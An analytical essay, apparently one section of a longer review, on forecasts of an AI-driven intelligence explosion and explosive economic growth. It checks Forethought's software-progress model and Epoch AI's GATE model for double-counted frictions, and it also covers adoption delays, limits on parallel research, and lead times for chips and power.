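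The deduction accounts for a decline in r after the vision data end, so it does not repeat anything in those data. The decline is also separate from the rising difficulty that β measures, because a constant β leaves r unchanged. The simulation later lowers r again, but only for progress made after full automation.

But the deduction is too large, because Forethought measures the ten orders of magnitude from the moment of full automation. If software must improve by three orders of magnitude before then, the distance from today is thirteen. The remaining share of r is then ten thirteenths instead of seven tenths, and r falls to 1.3. Correcting this raises the chance of acceleration only from 58% to 62%, but it shows how a forecast can include the same progress twice even when a deduction is justified.

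Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* suggests another possible deduction. Developers now improve training data by drawing on human experts and human work. Once AI systems surpass people, they will have to produce better data themselves, which Forethought expects to slow an explosion without stopping it. No historical estimate of r includes this problem, but a deduction for it may overlap with the worsening-returns step, which is meant to cover steeper returns in general.

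### Where Forethought avoids double counting

Forethought removes the worsening-returns deduction in a variant of the model that simulates the years before full automation. In this variant, AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first, and the boost grows to its full value over five years. The variant tracks software progress during those years directly, so Forethought restores r to 1.7.

The chance of ten years of progress within one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years rises only from 56% to 59%. The increase cannot all be attributed to the restored r, because Forethought also adds three orders of magnitude to the distance to the limits to account for the simulation's earlier start. The gradual boost works in the opposite direction. Davidson has said that with unchanged parameters the variant would produce a slower takeoff, because earlier systems would already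 have found the easiest improvements. A clean test would restore r, extend the distance and add the gradual boost one at a time.

The restored value of 1.7 also still includes both deductions for constant compute, even though the variant assumes that compute grows 4,096-fold during the five-year build-up. The deductions are appropriate once compute stops growing. Before that, they correct for a friction that is not yet present, unless the growing boost is meant to include all the benefits of extra compute.

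Forethought also checks for overlap in its estimate of how far software can improve. It assumes that the first fully automating AI will need about 10,000 times as much training computation as a human lifetime of learning, which leaves four orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people. It then adds up possible gains beyond that point, such as better data and better learning algorithms. Forethought reduced the top of its range for these further gains from 12 orders of magnitude to 10, partly because some of them might overlap. Here the risk is double counting gains rather than frictions, so the correction makes the forecast explosion smaller.

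A reader pointed out that the individual upper estimates added up to 14, not 12. Davidson agreed and tested the model with an upper end of 16 instead of 10. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of three years of progress barely changed.

### The initial speed-up

The initial speed-up matters about as much as r. If software kept its initial pace for a year, three years of AI progress would require a speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Forethought's range gives these speed-ups probabilities of 60% and 17%, almost exactly the published results. Halving every speed-up in the range to allow for compute bottlenecks would lower these probabilities to 35% and zero.

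Such a cut would mostly be double counting, because Forethought's sources already allow for bottlenecks.

| Source | Speed-up of software progress | Limits already included |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, direct estimate | 10 | Time and compute for experiments |
| Interviews, separate gains combined | 28 | Few, and the gains may overlap |
| Survey on working with less compute | 21 | Less compute for each researcher |
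| Simple economic model | 15 | A compute share of 0.5 and duplicated work |
| Estimate for an expert AI coder | 5 | Waiting for experiments and human decisions |

The interviews come from *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the same 900-fold increase in labour. Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. Their estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought doubled this to 10 because software accounts for only half of overall progress.

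The interviewers told the researchers to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate. Their answers therefore account for scarce compute but not for a halt in its growth. The answers are also average speeds over whole periods, rather than speeds on the first day after automation. One researcher expected three years of progress in about four months but ten years of progress in three or four years, so the average speed-up fell from 10-fold to about 3-fold. Another expected the speed-up to grow from 1.5-fold over three years of progress to 3-fold over thirty. Using such averages as a starting speed and then applying r counts part of the later slowdown or acceleration twice.

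*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the 21-fold speed-up in two stages. In a small poll, AI safety researchers thought they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they expected leading AI companies to depend more on compute. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so the forecast puts their speed-up at 7-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3. Without the change from 60% to 40%, the result would have been about 42, so the published figure already includes a reduction of about half for dependence on compute.

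Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated a 5-fold speed-up from an AI system that matches the best human coders but leaves the choice of experiments to people. In December 2025 they and their colleagues replaced the model behind this estimate. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before AI research is fully automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland had separately multiplied many individual gains to estimate a 417-fold speed-up from AI that matches the best researchers, but they considered this too high and used 25-fold instead.

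The economic model gives 15 with a compute share of 0.5, and 6 with the share of 0.67 from OpenAI's budget. An analyst who prefers the higher share should use it in the calculation, and should not also take a percentage off the result for scarce compute.

The four estimates for full automation have a geometric mean of 17, but Forethought chose a median of 8, both to be cautious and because it expected earlier AI systems to have already found many of the easier improvements. Ordinary progress before full automation does not justify such a cut, because growth in staff and compute has offset rising difficulty in the past. Only progress beyond what that growth can offset would slow the starting pace. Forethought does not estimate how much of this extra progress there will be, so the size of the cut is hard to check.

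The forecast may also omit a discount to the starting pace of software progress. The hardware-scale step implies that growing hardware produced seven sixteenths of measured software progress, so that part should disappear as soon as hardware stops growing. But Forethought lowers only r and leaves the recent doubling time at three months. Multiplying the starting pace by the remaining nine sixteenths would reduce the median initial speed-up from 8 to 4.5, and the chance of three years of progress in one year would fall from 60% to 40% if the pace then stayed constant. Applying the factor to the mean of 17 instead gives about 10. The cautious median of 8 may therefore be low enough to cover the missing correction, although Forethought chose it for other reasons.

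### Retraining time

Forethought avoids counting the same delay twice by treating the time needed to train new AI systems as part of the initial speed-up, and then modelling separately how retraining affects later acceleration. In the retraining variant, each doubling of the pace takes one extra doubling of software efficiency.

The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years from 17% to 19%. With an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace doubled once, so one extra doubling makes little difference. Retraining also makes progress slow down more gradually near the limits, because developers can let training runs lengthen again.

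Forethought's separate note on retraining found a threefold slowdown because it started with 100-day training runs, whereas the retraining variant assumes that runs have already become short by the time the explosion begins. At the median speed-up of 8, software doubles about every 11 days, or almost nine times during a single 100-day run. If developers have not shortened their training runs before the explosion begins, retraining is a new friction and the forecast needs a discount for it.

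### Whether the forecast is too precise

Some readers objected that the paper's equations and simulations look far more rigorous than its evidence allows. One asked why Forethought estimated the room for fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm at 3-fold to 30-fold, rather than 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits barely constrain the estimate. The same reader worried that people who saw only the headline numbers would overestimate the evidence behind them. Another reader suspected double counting among the parameters but was not sure.

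Davidson replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates the inputs in several ways. Without explicit equations, other people could not change the assumptions and see what follows. Davidson agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative and that its true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed. Davidson also removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper's forecast and added warnings about guesswork. The paper expresses little faith in its specific numbers.

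Forethought's range for r spans a factor of nine, so the difference between a median of 1.2 and one of 1.6 is small by comparison. But an analyst can find the overlap between the compute steps, or the missing correction to the starting pace, only because Forethought wrote down each adjustment. A forecaster who simply guessed that r was "probably a bit above 1" might have made the same mistakes without giving readers any way to find them.

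## Adding investment and adoption frictions to economy-wide models

A model of the whole economy has to describe how fast software improves, how much people invest in AI, how soon firms adopt it and where displaced workers go. Modellers usually fit some of these to data and derive the rest by assuming that someone makes the best possible decision. Because that assumption leaves out the past frictions that fitted numbers already include, the derived results may need a discount even for long-standing frictions such as underinvestment and slow adoption. The corrections and worked numbers below are original calculations unless the text credits a source.

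Epoch AI's *GATE* combines both kinds of ingredient. In the model, a planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, AI chips, other capital, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI systems and running them. By default, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop and makes these choices to maximise the discounted value of people's consumption. The productivity of software research, by contrast, is based on observed growth.

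### The software constant

*GATE* uses the law of motion for software, with research input measured in dollars. It assumes that software efficiency grows at 70% a year while the world spends $5 billion a year on software research. With efficiency defined as 1 at the start and λ at 0.14, this gives

θ = 0.7 × 5,000,000,000^(−0.14) ≈ 0.0307

The 70% is a continuous rate, so efficiency doubles about once a year. The $5 billion is a rough estimate based on 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each. θ already reflects whatever slowed those researchers. If an analyst cut θ by a fifth to account for delays, software would initially grow at 56% a year, which contradicts the 70% used to set θ.

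Solving for θ also makes the model less sensitive to errors in the spending estimate. If the world spent $20 billion, θ would be 18% lower, but growth would still start at 70%. An error in the growth rate would still affect the model. Using Epoch AI's current best guess of a 10-fold improvement per year would raise θ 3.3-fold.

However, θ does not limit how much the planner spends. *GATE* puts no adjustment cost on research budgets, so the planner could raise software research spending from $5 billion to $500 billion in the first year, which would increase growth from 70% to 133%. The constant does not include the reluctance of companies and governments to fund research.

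### Three values for one exponent

The appendix to *GATE* gives λ for software as 0.4 in one place and 0.14 in another, and a table lists the default as 0.0625. The 0.0625 is probably a misprint, since it lies outside the range of 0.14 to 1 printed beside it, and the hardware table has 0.0625 and 0.14 the other way round. With θ at 0.0307, only a λ of 0.14 reproduces the 70% starting growth, since 0.0625 would give 12% a year and 0.4 about 23,000%.

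Of the other two values, the 0.4 is meant to measure how much progress responds to more research labour. It comes from the chess data of Erdil and colleagues, who in fact counted tests of the program. *GATE* multiplies the 0.4 by 0.35 because it assumes that 1% more money buys only 0.35% more research labour.

β is 0.32, which is 0.4 divided by an r of 1.25. It stays at 0.32 when λ falls to 0.14. This looks like an inconsistency, but it follows from the change of units, because ideas get harder to find at the same rate whether the modeller counts people or dollars. The returns to research are 1.25 for labour and 0.44 for money.

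The gap between those two figures is a friction in hiring. *GATE* suggests that users who believe in strong human bottlenecks can lower λ to get more conservative results. But the default λ is already 65% lower for this reason, so a further cut would double count the friction unless the user thinks hiring is harder than the 0.35 implies. After automation, λ should probably be raised instead, and could rise towards 0.4, because a company that can rent more AI researchers no longer has to compete for a few thousand people. At 0.4, a 100-fold increase in spending would speed up progress 6.3-fold instead of 1.9-fold, provided the modeller also resets θ.

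Measuring research in dollars also means that AI systems speed up software research in this model only by making the economy richer. The model therefore leaves out the direct loop from better software to more automated researchers. This omission makes the forecast too slow, and no friction discount can correct for it.

### The cost of building quickly

Factories and data centres cost more when firms build them in a hurry. To add an amount I to the existing capital stock K in a year, the planner must spend

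I + a · I² / (2K)

The second term is the adjustment cost. The default value of a is one year, which *GATE* bases partly on British data from 1970 to 2000. The adjustment cost for compute is steeper, with spending rising with roughly the fourth power of the building rate when that rate is high. The table shows what the two formulas imply at the default settings.

| Capital added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Spending lost, ordinary capital | Spending lost, compute |
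|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 100% | 33% | 90% |

According to a note in the paper's parameter table, firms that spend an amount equal to the whole capital stock in one year lose around 70% of that spending. But the equation implies a loss of 27%, because setting I + I²/(2K) equal to K gives an I of 0.73K. A reader who relied on the note would think the friction was more than twice as strong as it is.

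For ordinary capital, the formula applies the incremental friction rule automatically. It adds little cost when building proceeds at the usual pace and more as the pace rises, so a separate discount for construction delays would count them twice.

The compute version is more doubtful. *GATE* assumes that 30% of chips need replacing each year, so the planner loses 57% of its spending even when it only keeps the stock constant. The starting price of compute is also based on the roughly $40,000 that buyers paid for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023, when such chips were scarce. That price already included some premium for rapid expansion, and the adjustment cost adds another. At the default settings, the world's usable AI compute is worth about $10 billion at this price, and spending $200 billion a year adds only about $13 billion worth. An analyst worried about chip shortages should check whether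 this loss is already too large before adding a discount.

### A wedge between private and social returns

Companies capture only part of the value of their research because others learn from it, so they invest less than a planner who counts all the benefits would. An optional add-on in *GATE* represents this with an "R&D wedge", ξ, which has a default value of 8.

The paper describes the wedge in two incompatible ways, as something that "directly reduces the productivity of R&D investments" and as something that scales down the returns the planner perceives. The solution method shows that the second description is right. The program first solves the planner's problem with a false law of motion, in which research spending counts as only I/ξ. It then keeps the planner's choices and runs the economy with the original law of motion, which does not contain ξ, so the wedge never changes actual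 research productivity.

The printed formula for the perceived return on an extra dollar, θ · λ · S^(−β) · (I/ξ)^(λ−1), mistakenly omits a factor of 1/ξ that comes from differentiating (I/ξ)^λ. Because λ − 1 is negative, a larger wedge ξ in the formula as printed makes research look more attractive, about six times as attractive at the default. With the missing factor restored, a wedge of 8 lowers the perceived return by 25%.

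The next table compares this with two other readings, assuming that the planner's valuation of better software stays the same.

| Reading of a wedge of 8 | Research spending | Software growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending seems to count for one eighth | 29% lower | 5% slower |
| The return on an extra dollar seems to be one eighth | 91% lower | 29% slower |
| Spending really counts for one eighth | Unchanged | 25% slower |

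The first row follows from the corrected equation, while the second matches a looser description in the appendix. Both correct an idealised choice, since nobody fitted the planner's budget to companies' actual spending. The third would double count, because at $5 billion of spending software would grow at 52% a year instead of the 70% that θ was set to reproduce.

A user might instead adjust ξ until the planner spends as much on research as real companies do. The calibrated wedge would then absorb every reason companies spend less than the planner, including caution and lack of finance. Adding a second friction for cautious investors would count their caution twice.

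Davidson's 2023 takeoff model assumes that investment speeds up once enough important actors recognise what AI could do, rather than deriving spending from expected profits. Davidson called this a significant weakness and noted that takeoff would be slower if AI companies could not capture enough of the value they create to pay for larger training runs. Slowing the forecast to account for that possibility would not double count anything in the model's estimates of research productivity.

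### Investors who are unsure about AI

A second add-on makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. The planner considers several possible paths (five by default) that start out identical. One leads to full automation, while the others level off at lower shares of tasks. This uncertainty makes the planner invest less, but the true path always reaches full automation.

Suppose the planner initially gives each of the five paths a 20% probability, and the four false ones level off at different points. When automation passes the first of these points, the planner rules out one path and raises the probability of full automation to 25%. Passing the next three points raises it to 33%, 50% and then 100%. The friction is therefore strongest early on and disappears before automation is complete, so a constant percentage discount for investor doubt would be too small at the start and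 too large at the end.

This add-on also affects only choices, so it does not double count the research frictions in θ. It could overlap with the discount rate, which is 5% by default and follows the rates that governments use for public projects. A user who raised the rate to represent nervous investors and then switched on the add-on would count their nervousness twice.

### Adoption and the movement of workers

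*GATE* sets the share of tasks already automated at 10%, partly by finding the value at which the model's planner would spend as much on computing as the world did. If firms adopted computers slowly, they spent less on them, and the inferred share is lower. The 10% therefore reflects past adoption delays, but their effect shrinks as automation proceeds. The share rises with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches 100%, so halfway through the transition it is 55% if it started at 10% and 60% if it started at 20%.

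After the start, the planner can automate a task as soon as AI systems have enough compute to perform it. The model includes no delay for firms to redesign jobs, retrain staff or wait for regulators. The paper lists rules that protect the work of lawyers and judges as a possible addition to a future version. A discount for slow adoption is therefore justified for this model, even if firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted earlier technologies.

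The same applies to workers whose tasks disappear. Users can choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move at once to tasks that AI cannot yet do (the default) or never work again. With the same capital stock and enough AI labour that automated tasks no longer hold back production, output is 36% lower in the second case than in the first when half of all tasks are automated, and 78% lower when 90% are. At full automation the two cases are the same. *GATE* describes the effect on the overall growth path as typically modest, but a forecast for the years just before full automation could depend heavily on which case is chosen.

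Davidson's 2023 model makes the same optimistic assumption, that when AI automates a fifth of tasks, workers immediately move to the other four fifths. Davidson defended this for tools that speed up part of a job, such as coding assistants, but called it wrong for AI that replaces a whole occupation. Modelling the delays would make takeoff slower, but Davidson expected them to matter less for AI research than for the wider economy. AI might replace all truck drivers at once, but it is more likely to take over part of each researcher's work. Since AI research largely determines takeoff speed in the model, Davidson did not expect the delays to change the results much. An analyst can therefore lower a forecast of economic output to account for slow retraining without lowering the forecast of AI capabilities by the same percentage.

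### A pace of automation fitted to history

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts from American automation since 1950. In its model, production is a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper. The tasks are strong complements, so slow ones hold back the rest. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as much.

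In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking an AI system to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They called this use of an AI system the weakest part of their analysis. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

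These dates record when machines did the work, which may be long after they became able to do it. Firms in the model switch without delay, as the planner in *GATE* does, but Jones and Tonetti chose the productivity of machines so that the model matches the observed pace of automation. If real firms waited years before buying a machine, the fitted model understates how productive the machine was during those years.

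Suppose that firms have always adopted machines 20 years after they became worthwhile. If the share of tasks done by people falls by 1.7% a year, people would then do about 40% more tasks than necessary, or 19% of all tasks in 2023 instead of 14%. The model's forecast already includes this delay because the model is calibrated to historical data. Adding another 20 years would be right only if AI took 40 years to spread. If AI took 10 years, the analyst should make the forecast a decade earlier.

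Adoption delays need different treatment in the model's two main scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, and incomes become infinite around 2060. The first scenario already includes the average adoption delays of American business, but the second includes only those of computer makers. In the January draft, machines took over 4.2% of the remaining human tasks each year in the computer industry but 1.6% in retail. Part of that gap exists because computer production is easier to automate, but part may come from slower adoption in retail. An extra delay for shops, hospitals or schools could therefore be justified in the second scenario.

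Both scenarios already allow for tasks that are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes these tasks severe bottlenecks. They note that the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if cheap computing cannot replace other inputs. A further discount for bottlenecks would count them twice.

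*GATE* may understate bottlenecks. It uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, taken from studies of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because they also reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks, the economy's effective labour would rise 5.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.6 but 2.7-fold at 0.3. An analyst who agrees with Jones and Tonetti should lower the elasticity, which also adjusts the size of the bottleneck as automation proceeds.

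The historical pace also depends on how researchers measure it. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses the fall in labour's share of income, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, as a benchmark and equates each point with one more percent of tasks automated. The task lists in the January draft imply about 0.7 points a year. The two measures can differ this much because automation raises capital's share of income while cheaper machines reduce it. Neither needs a further deduction for past adoption delays, but confusing them would cause an error much larger than most friction discounts. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* also considers sudden increases of 1, 5 and 10 points, because AI could automate more tasks, and faster, than earlier technologies did.

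Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly doubt that the historical pace will last. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, because automation will come earlier. This is an argument for raising the forecast. The January draft of Jones and Tonetti tested a milder upward correction, a one-time 25% increase in research productivity. After 20 years, output was 22% above its old trend, compared with 4% without the increase. They acknowledged that the 25% was somewhat arbitrary, and an extra adoption delay added without evidence would be too.

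### Automation shares as assumptions

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the software loop to the rest of the economy. Discoveries in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite.

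Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, so it already includes the usual delays in AI research. But they assume the automation shares, so the simulation shows what follows from 5% automation elsewhere, but not how long firms will take to reach it. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, likewise makes the boost to the wider economy conditional on that economy using AI throughout.

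An analyst who expects slow adoption should therefore delay the date at which other sectors reach 5%, without changing the returns to software research. Slow adoption could also change the outcome, since Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The trend in AI progress provides little evidence about whether hospitals or construction firms will automate new tasks that fast.

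### Slow organisations

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a general case for slow adoption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks.

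Organisations were also slow to change in the past, so the argument does not by itself justify a discount. Its consequences vary by model.

| Model | Past organisational delays already included | Possible further discount |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Only in the starting share of automated tasks | The time firms need to adopt AI once it can do a task |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Those of American business | Any evidence that AI spreads more slowly than earlier technologies |
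| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry pattern | Those of computer makers | Slower adoption in other industries |
| Davidson and colleagues | Those within AI research | The time other sectors need to reach 5% automation |

Jones and Tonetti already assume that machines are much worse at some tasks than at others and that firms automate the hardest ones last. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks would therefore be new evidence of a slowdown, and justify a discount in their model, only if open-ended tasks are harder to automate with AI than the last human tasks were with earlier machines.

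Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is strongest when AI improves much faster than past technology. Suppose again that firms adopt machines 20 years after they become worthwhile, but that AI becomes able to take over 10% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%. Once that pace has lasted 20 years, people do 7.4 times as many tasks as necessary, compared with 1.4 times at the historical pace. A model fitted to history already includes the factor of 1.4, so the analyst should multiply its forecast of the remaining human tasks by about five, even though organisations are adapting as fast as before.

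## Frictions that the historical record could not show

A laboratory of 50 people may never have run short of electricity or distinct research questions, so its record can't show how a team a thousand times larger would cope with such shortages. The calculations below are original unless a source is cited.

### A range test

An analyst can look for missing frictions by comparing the size and speed of the growth in research input during the estimation window with those in the forecast. In Forethought's scenario, research labour rises 900-fold when AI systems replace human researchers. OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, so the jump equals ln(900)/0.85, or about eight years of growth. The OpenAI data cover roughly three years, and three years of growth at that rate would multiply the staff only about 13-fold.

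Other records differ more from what is being forecast. The second row of the table comes from *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, an online post in which a company's research staff doubles every year. The post counts each doubling as a 1.6-fold rise in effective labour, to allow for duplicated work, and estimates that this labour and a 4-fold rise in hardware together improve algorithms 3-fold to 4-fold a year.

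| Record | Growth of research input | Time to grow 900-fold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff since late 2022 | 2.3-fold a year | 8 years |
| Staff in the online post | 2-fold a year | 10 years |
| Tests of the chess program Stockfish | 23% a year | About 30 years |
| Research on chip density | 18-fold in about four decades | About 100 years |
| Research in the US economy, 1948–2014 | About 30-fold in 66 years | About 130 years |

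Size and speed of growth matter for different frictions. The number of research questions that people can usefully pursue at once depends on the size of the effort. Frictions from management methods and building projects depend more on how fast the effort grows, because these take time to adapt. If OpenAI took eight years to grow 900-fold, it would have that time to learn how to run such a large organisation, whereas in Forethought's scenario it would have none.

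The analyst should also compare the ratios between inputs. At OpenAI, compute grew faster than staff, so compute per researcher rose every year. If labour jumped 900-fold on fixed hardware, each researcher would have 1/900 as much compute. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss breakthroughs that show their benefits only at large scale, such as the transformer. A researcher who can run only small experiments might discard such an idea after a disappointing test.

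A forecast that fails the range test depends on assumptions that the data cannot support, though it is not necessarily too fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, uses the law of motion with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, and lets the effective number of researchers grow fivefold a year for a decade, to nearly ten million times its starting level. Technology then improves about 50-fold, which equals more than 300 years of ordinary progress. If at most 1,000 times today's research effort could be useful at any one time during that decade, the same equation would give roughly a sevenfold improvement, which is still about 150 years of ordinary progress. The historical record could not reveal such a ceiling.

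### A ceiling on useful research

In standard models, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (Trammell, 2026) adds a ceiling on that speed.

The argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A second factory can double the output of goods by doing the same work as the first, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's results. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have researchers do them at the same time, and combine the results.

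Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. One example is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line side by side. Another is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project. If I is the raw research input and P is the largest input that current parallelization technology can put to use, the scarcer of the two determines progress:

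effective research input = min(I, P)

If P is 100 times today's research effort, a 900-fold increase in labour has the same effect as a 100-fold increase. This would reduce the initial speed-up from 15-fold to about 6-fold in the simple economic model that Forethought used as one of its sources.

Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations cannot start until others finish. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes the related, more general argument that some computing problems do not divide efficiently among parallel processors. If each round of experiments takes two weeks and depends on the last, a laboratory completes 26 rounds a year however many experiments it runs in each. It could shorten the rounds with faster chips but not with more chips.

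Trying everything at once is infeasible. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

The second reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Better tools can let more researchers do this, but developing those tools is itself research and has its own limit.

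### Three cases

After the initial jump, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the standard result holds. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

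A simplified version of the software loop shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose P is proportional to S^φ, while raw research input is proportional to S. When P is the scarcer of the two, the law of motion becomes

g = constant · S^(φ·λ − β)

Growth then accelerates only if φ · r is above 1. The table uses the earlier example with λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one month. P and I start equal.

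| φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 93% | Infinite series of doublings takes 15 months |
| 0.9 | 97% | Infinite series of doublings takes 37 months |
| 0.83 | 100% | One doubling a month |
| 0.7 | 106% | Progress keeps slowing down |

A modest difference in φ therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown, and historical data provide almost no information about φ. If research input I was usually scarcer than P in the past, as Trammell believes, min(I, P) equaled I throughout the estimation window. The fitted λ and β would be the same whether P was twice as large as I or a million times as large.

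If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research inputs, self-improvement with fixed inputs does not explode in Trammell's model either, because a ceiling can only reduce the effect of extra research. A fixed-compute return below 1 is therefore still evidence against an explosion, but a return above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

An analyst who adds a ceiling to a model should keep λ at its fitted value. That value already accounts for duplication below the ceiling, so lowering λ as well would count the duplication twice.

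### How well AI systems divide work

Early evidence on parallelization technology is mixed. *Claim Plane* (2026) studied pairs of AI coding agents whose changes could conflict when merged. Requiring agents to claim parts of the code before writing more than doubled the pairs' success rate. But the system did this by making the agents take turns in nearly every run, even when their work did not conflict. A more flexible version allowed more parallel work but blocked undeclared changes in more than half of the runs.

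These were coding tasks rather than research, and better scheduling may solve much of the problem. But if two agents can already interfere with each other, a forecaster should not assume that a million will cooperate smoothly. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts more broadly that many agents working in parallel will dramatically increase capability.

Davidson gave two reasons for optimism in an earlier exchange about the 2023 takeoff model. Human research has diminishing returns partly because the average quality of researchers falls as a field grows, whereas the millionth copy of an AI system is as good as the first. Developers can also run fewer copies at a higher speed, which helps most when parallel work is inefficient.

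Suppose λ is 0.6 and thinking is the only input to research. With 900 times as many researchers at human speed, progress is 59 times faster. With 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast, it is 231 times faster, because faster thinking also shortens the steps researchers must take in sequence. This advantage shrinks when researchers have to wait for experiments, since thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner.

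Historical data may be more useful if researchers study individual discoveries instead of growth rates. Trammell suggests examining the improvements programmers made in a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. If the improvements work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if they depend strongly on each other, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

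### When everyone responds at once

Some limits appear only when a whole industry or country does what one company or person did before. For example, Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 increase in American college tuition subsidies. With wages held constant, as small-scale studies implicitly assume, enrolment rose by 5.3%. But a national subsidy produces more graduates, which lowers the wage advantage of a degree and makes college less attractive. When the simulation let wages adjust, enrolment rose by only 0.46%.

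AI companies face a similar effect when they buy chips. A small company that doubles its spending gets about twice as many chips, because its order is too small to affect the price. Suppose that a 1% higher price leads manufacturers to supply 0.5% more chips. If the whole industry doubles its spending, the price rises by 59% and the number of chips by only 26%. A modeller who estimated the return on spending from single companies would therefore overestimate the return for the industry.

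Industry-wide data already include past price rises, so a further discount for rising prices is justified only if prices will respond more strongly in future. A forecast of a software intelligence explosion assumes that the number of chips stays constant, so lowering the forecast because chips are scarce counts the fixed hardware twice.

### Lead times for chips, power and data centres

Large orders also take longer to fill. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long AI projects of different sizes take from planning to deployment.

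| Compute investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Close to zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

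Estimates of software progress draw mostly on years when AI developers rented or bought their chips. A model calibrated to those years reflects lead times of about six months at most, so longer delays in the future are a new friction for any forecast in which compute keeps growing.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although elsewhere in the same analysis Epoch implies eight months and considers four plausible. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to about 2035, slowing average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

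Power and chip production both add to the delay. Colossus, xAI's data centre, used about 300 megawatts, and a cluster ten times larger would need several times the output of most power plants that Epoch AI considered. The largest American plants it compared, between 100 and 1,000 megawatts, took two to six years to build. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, made 1 to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, but a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

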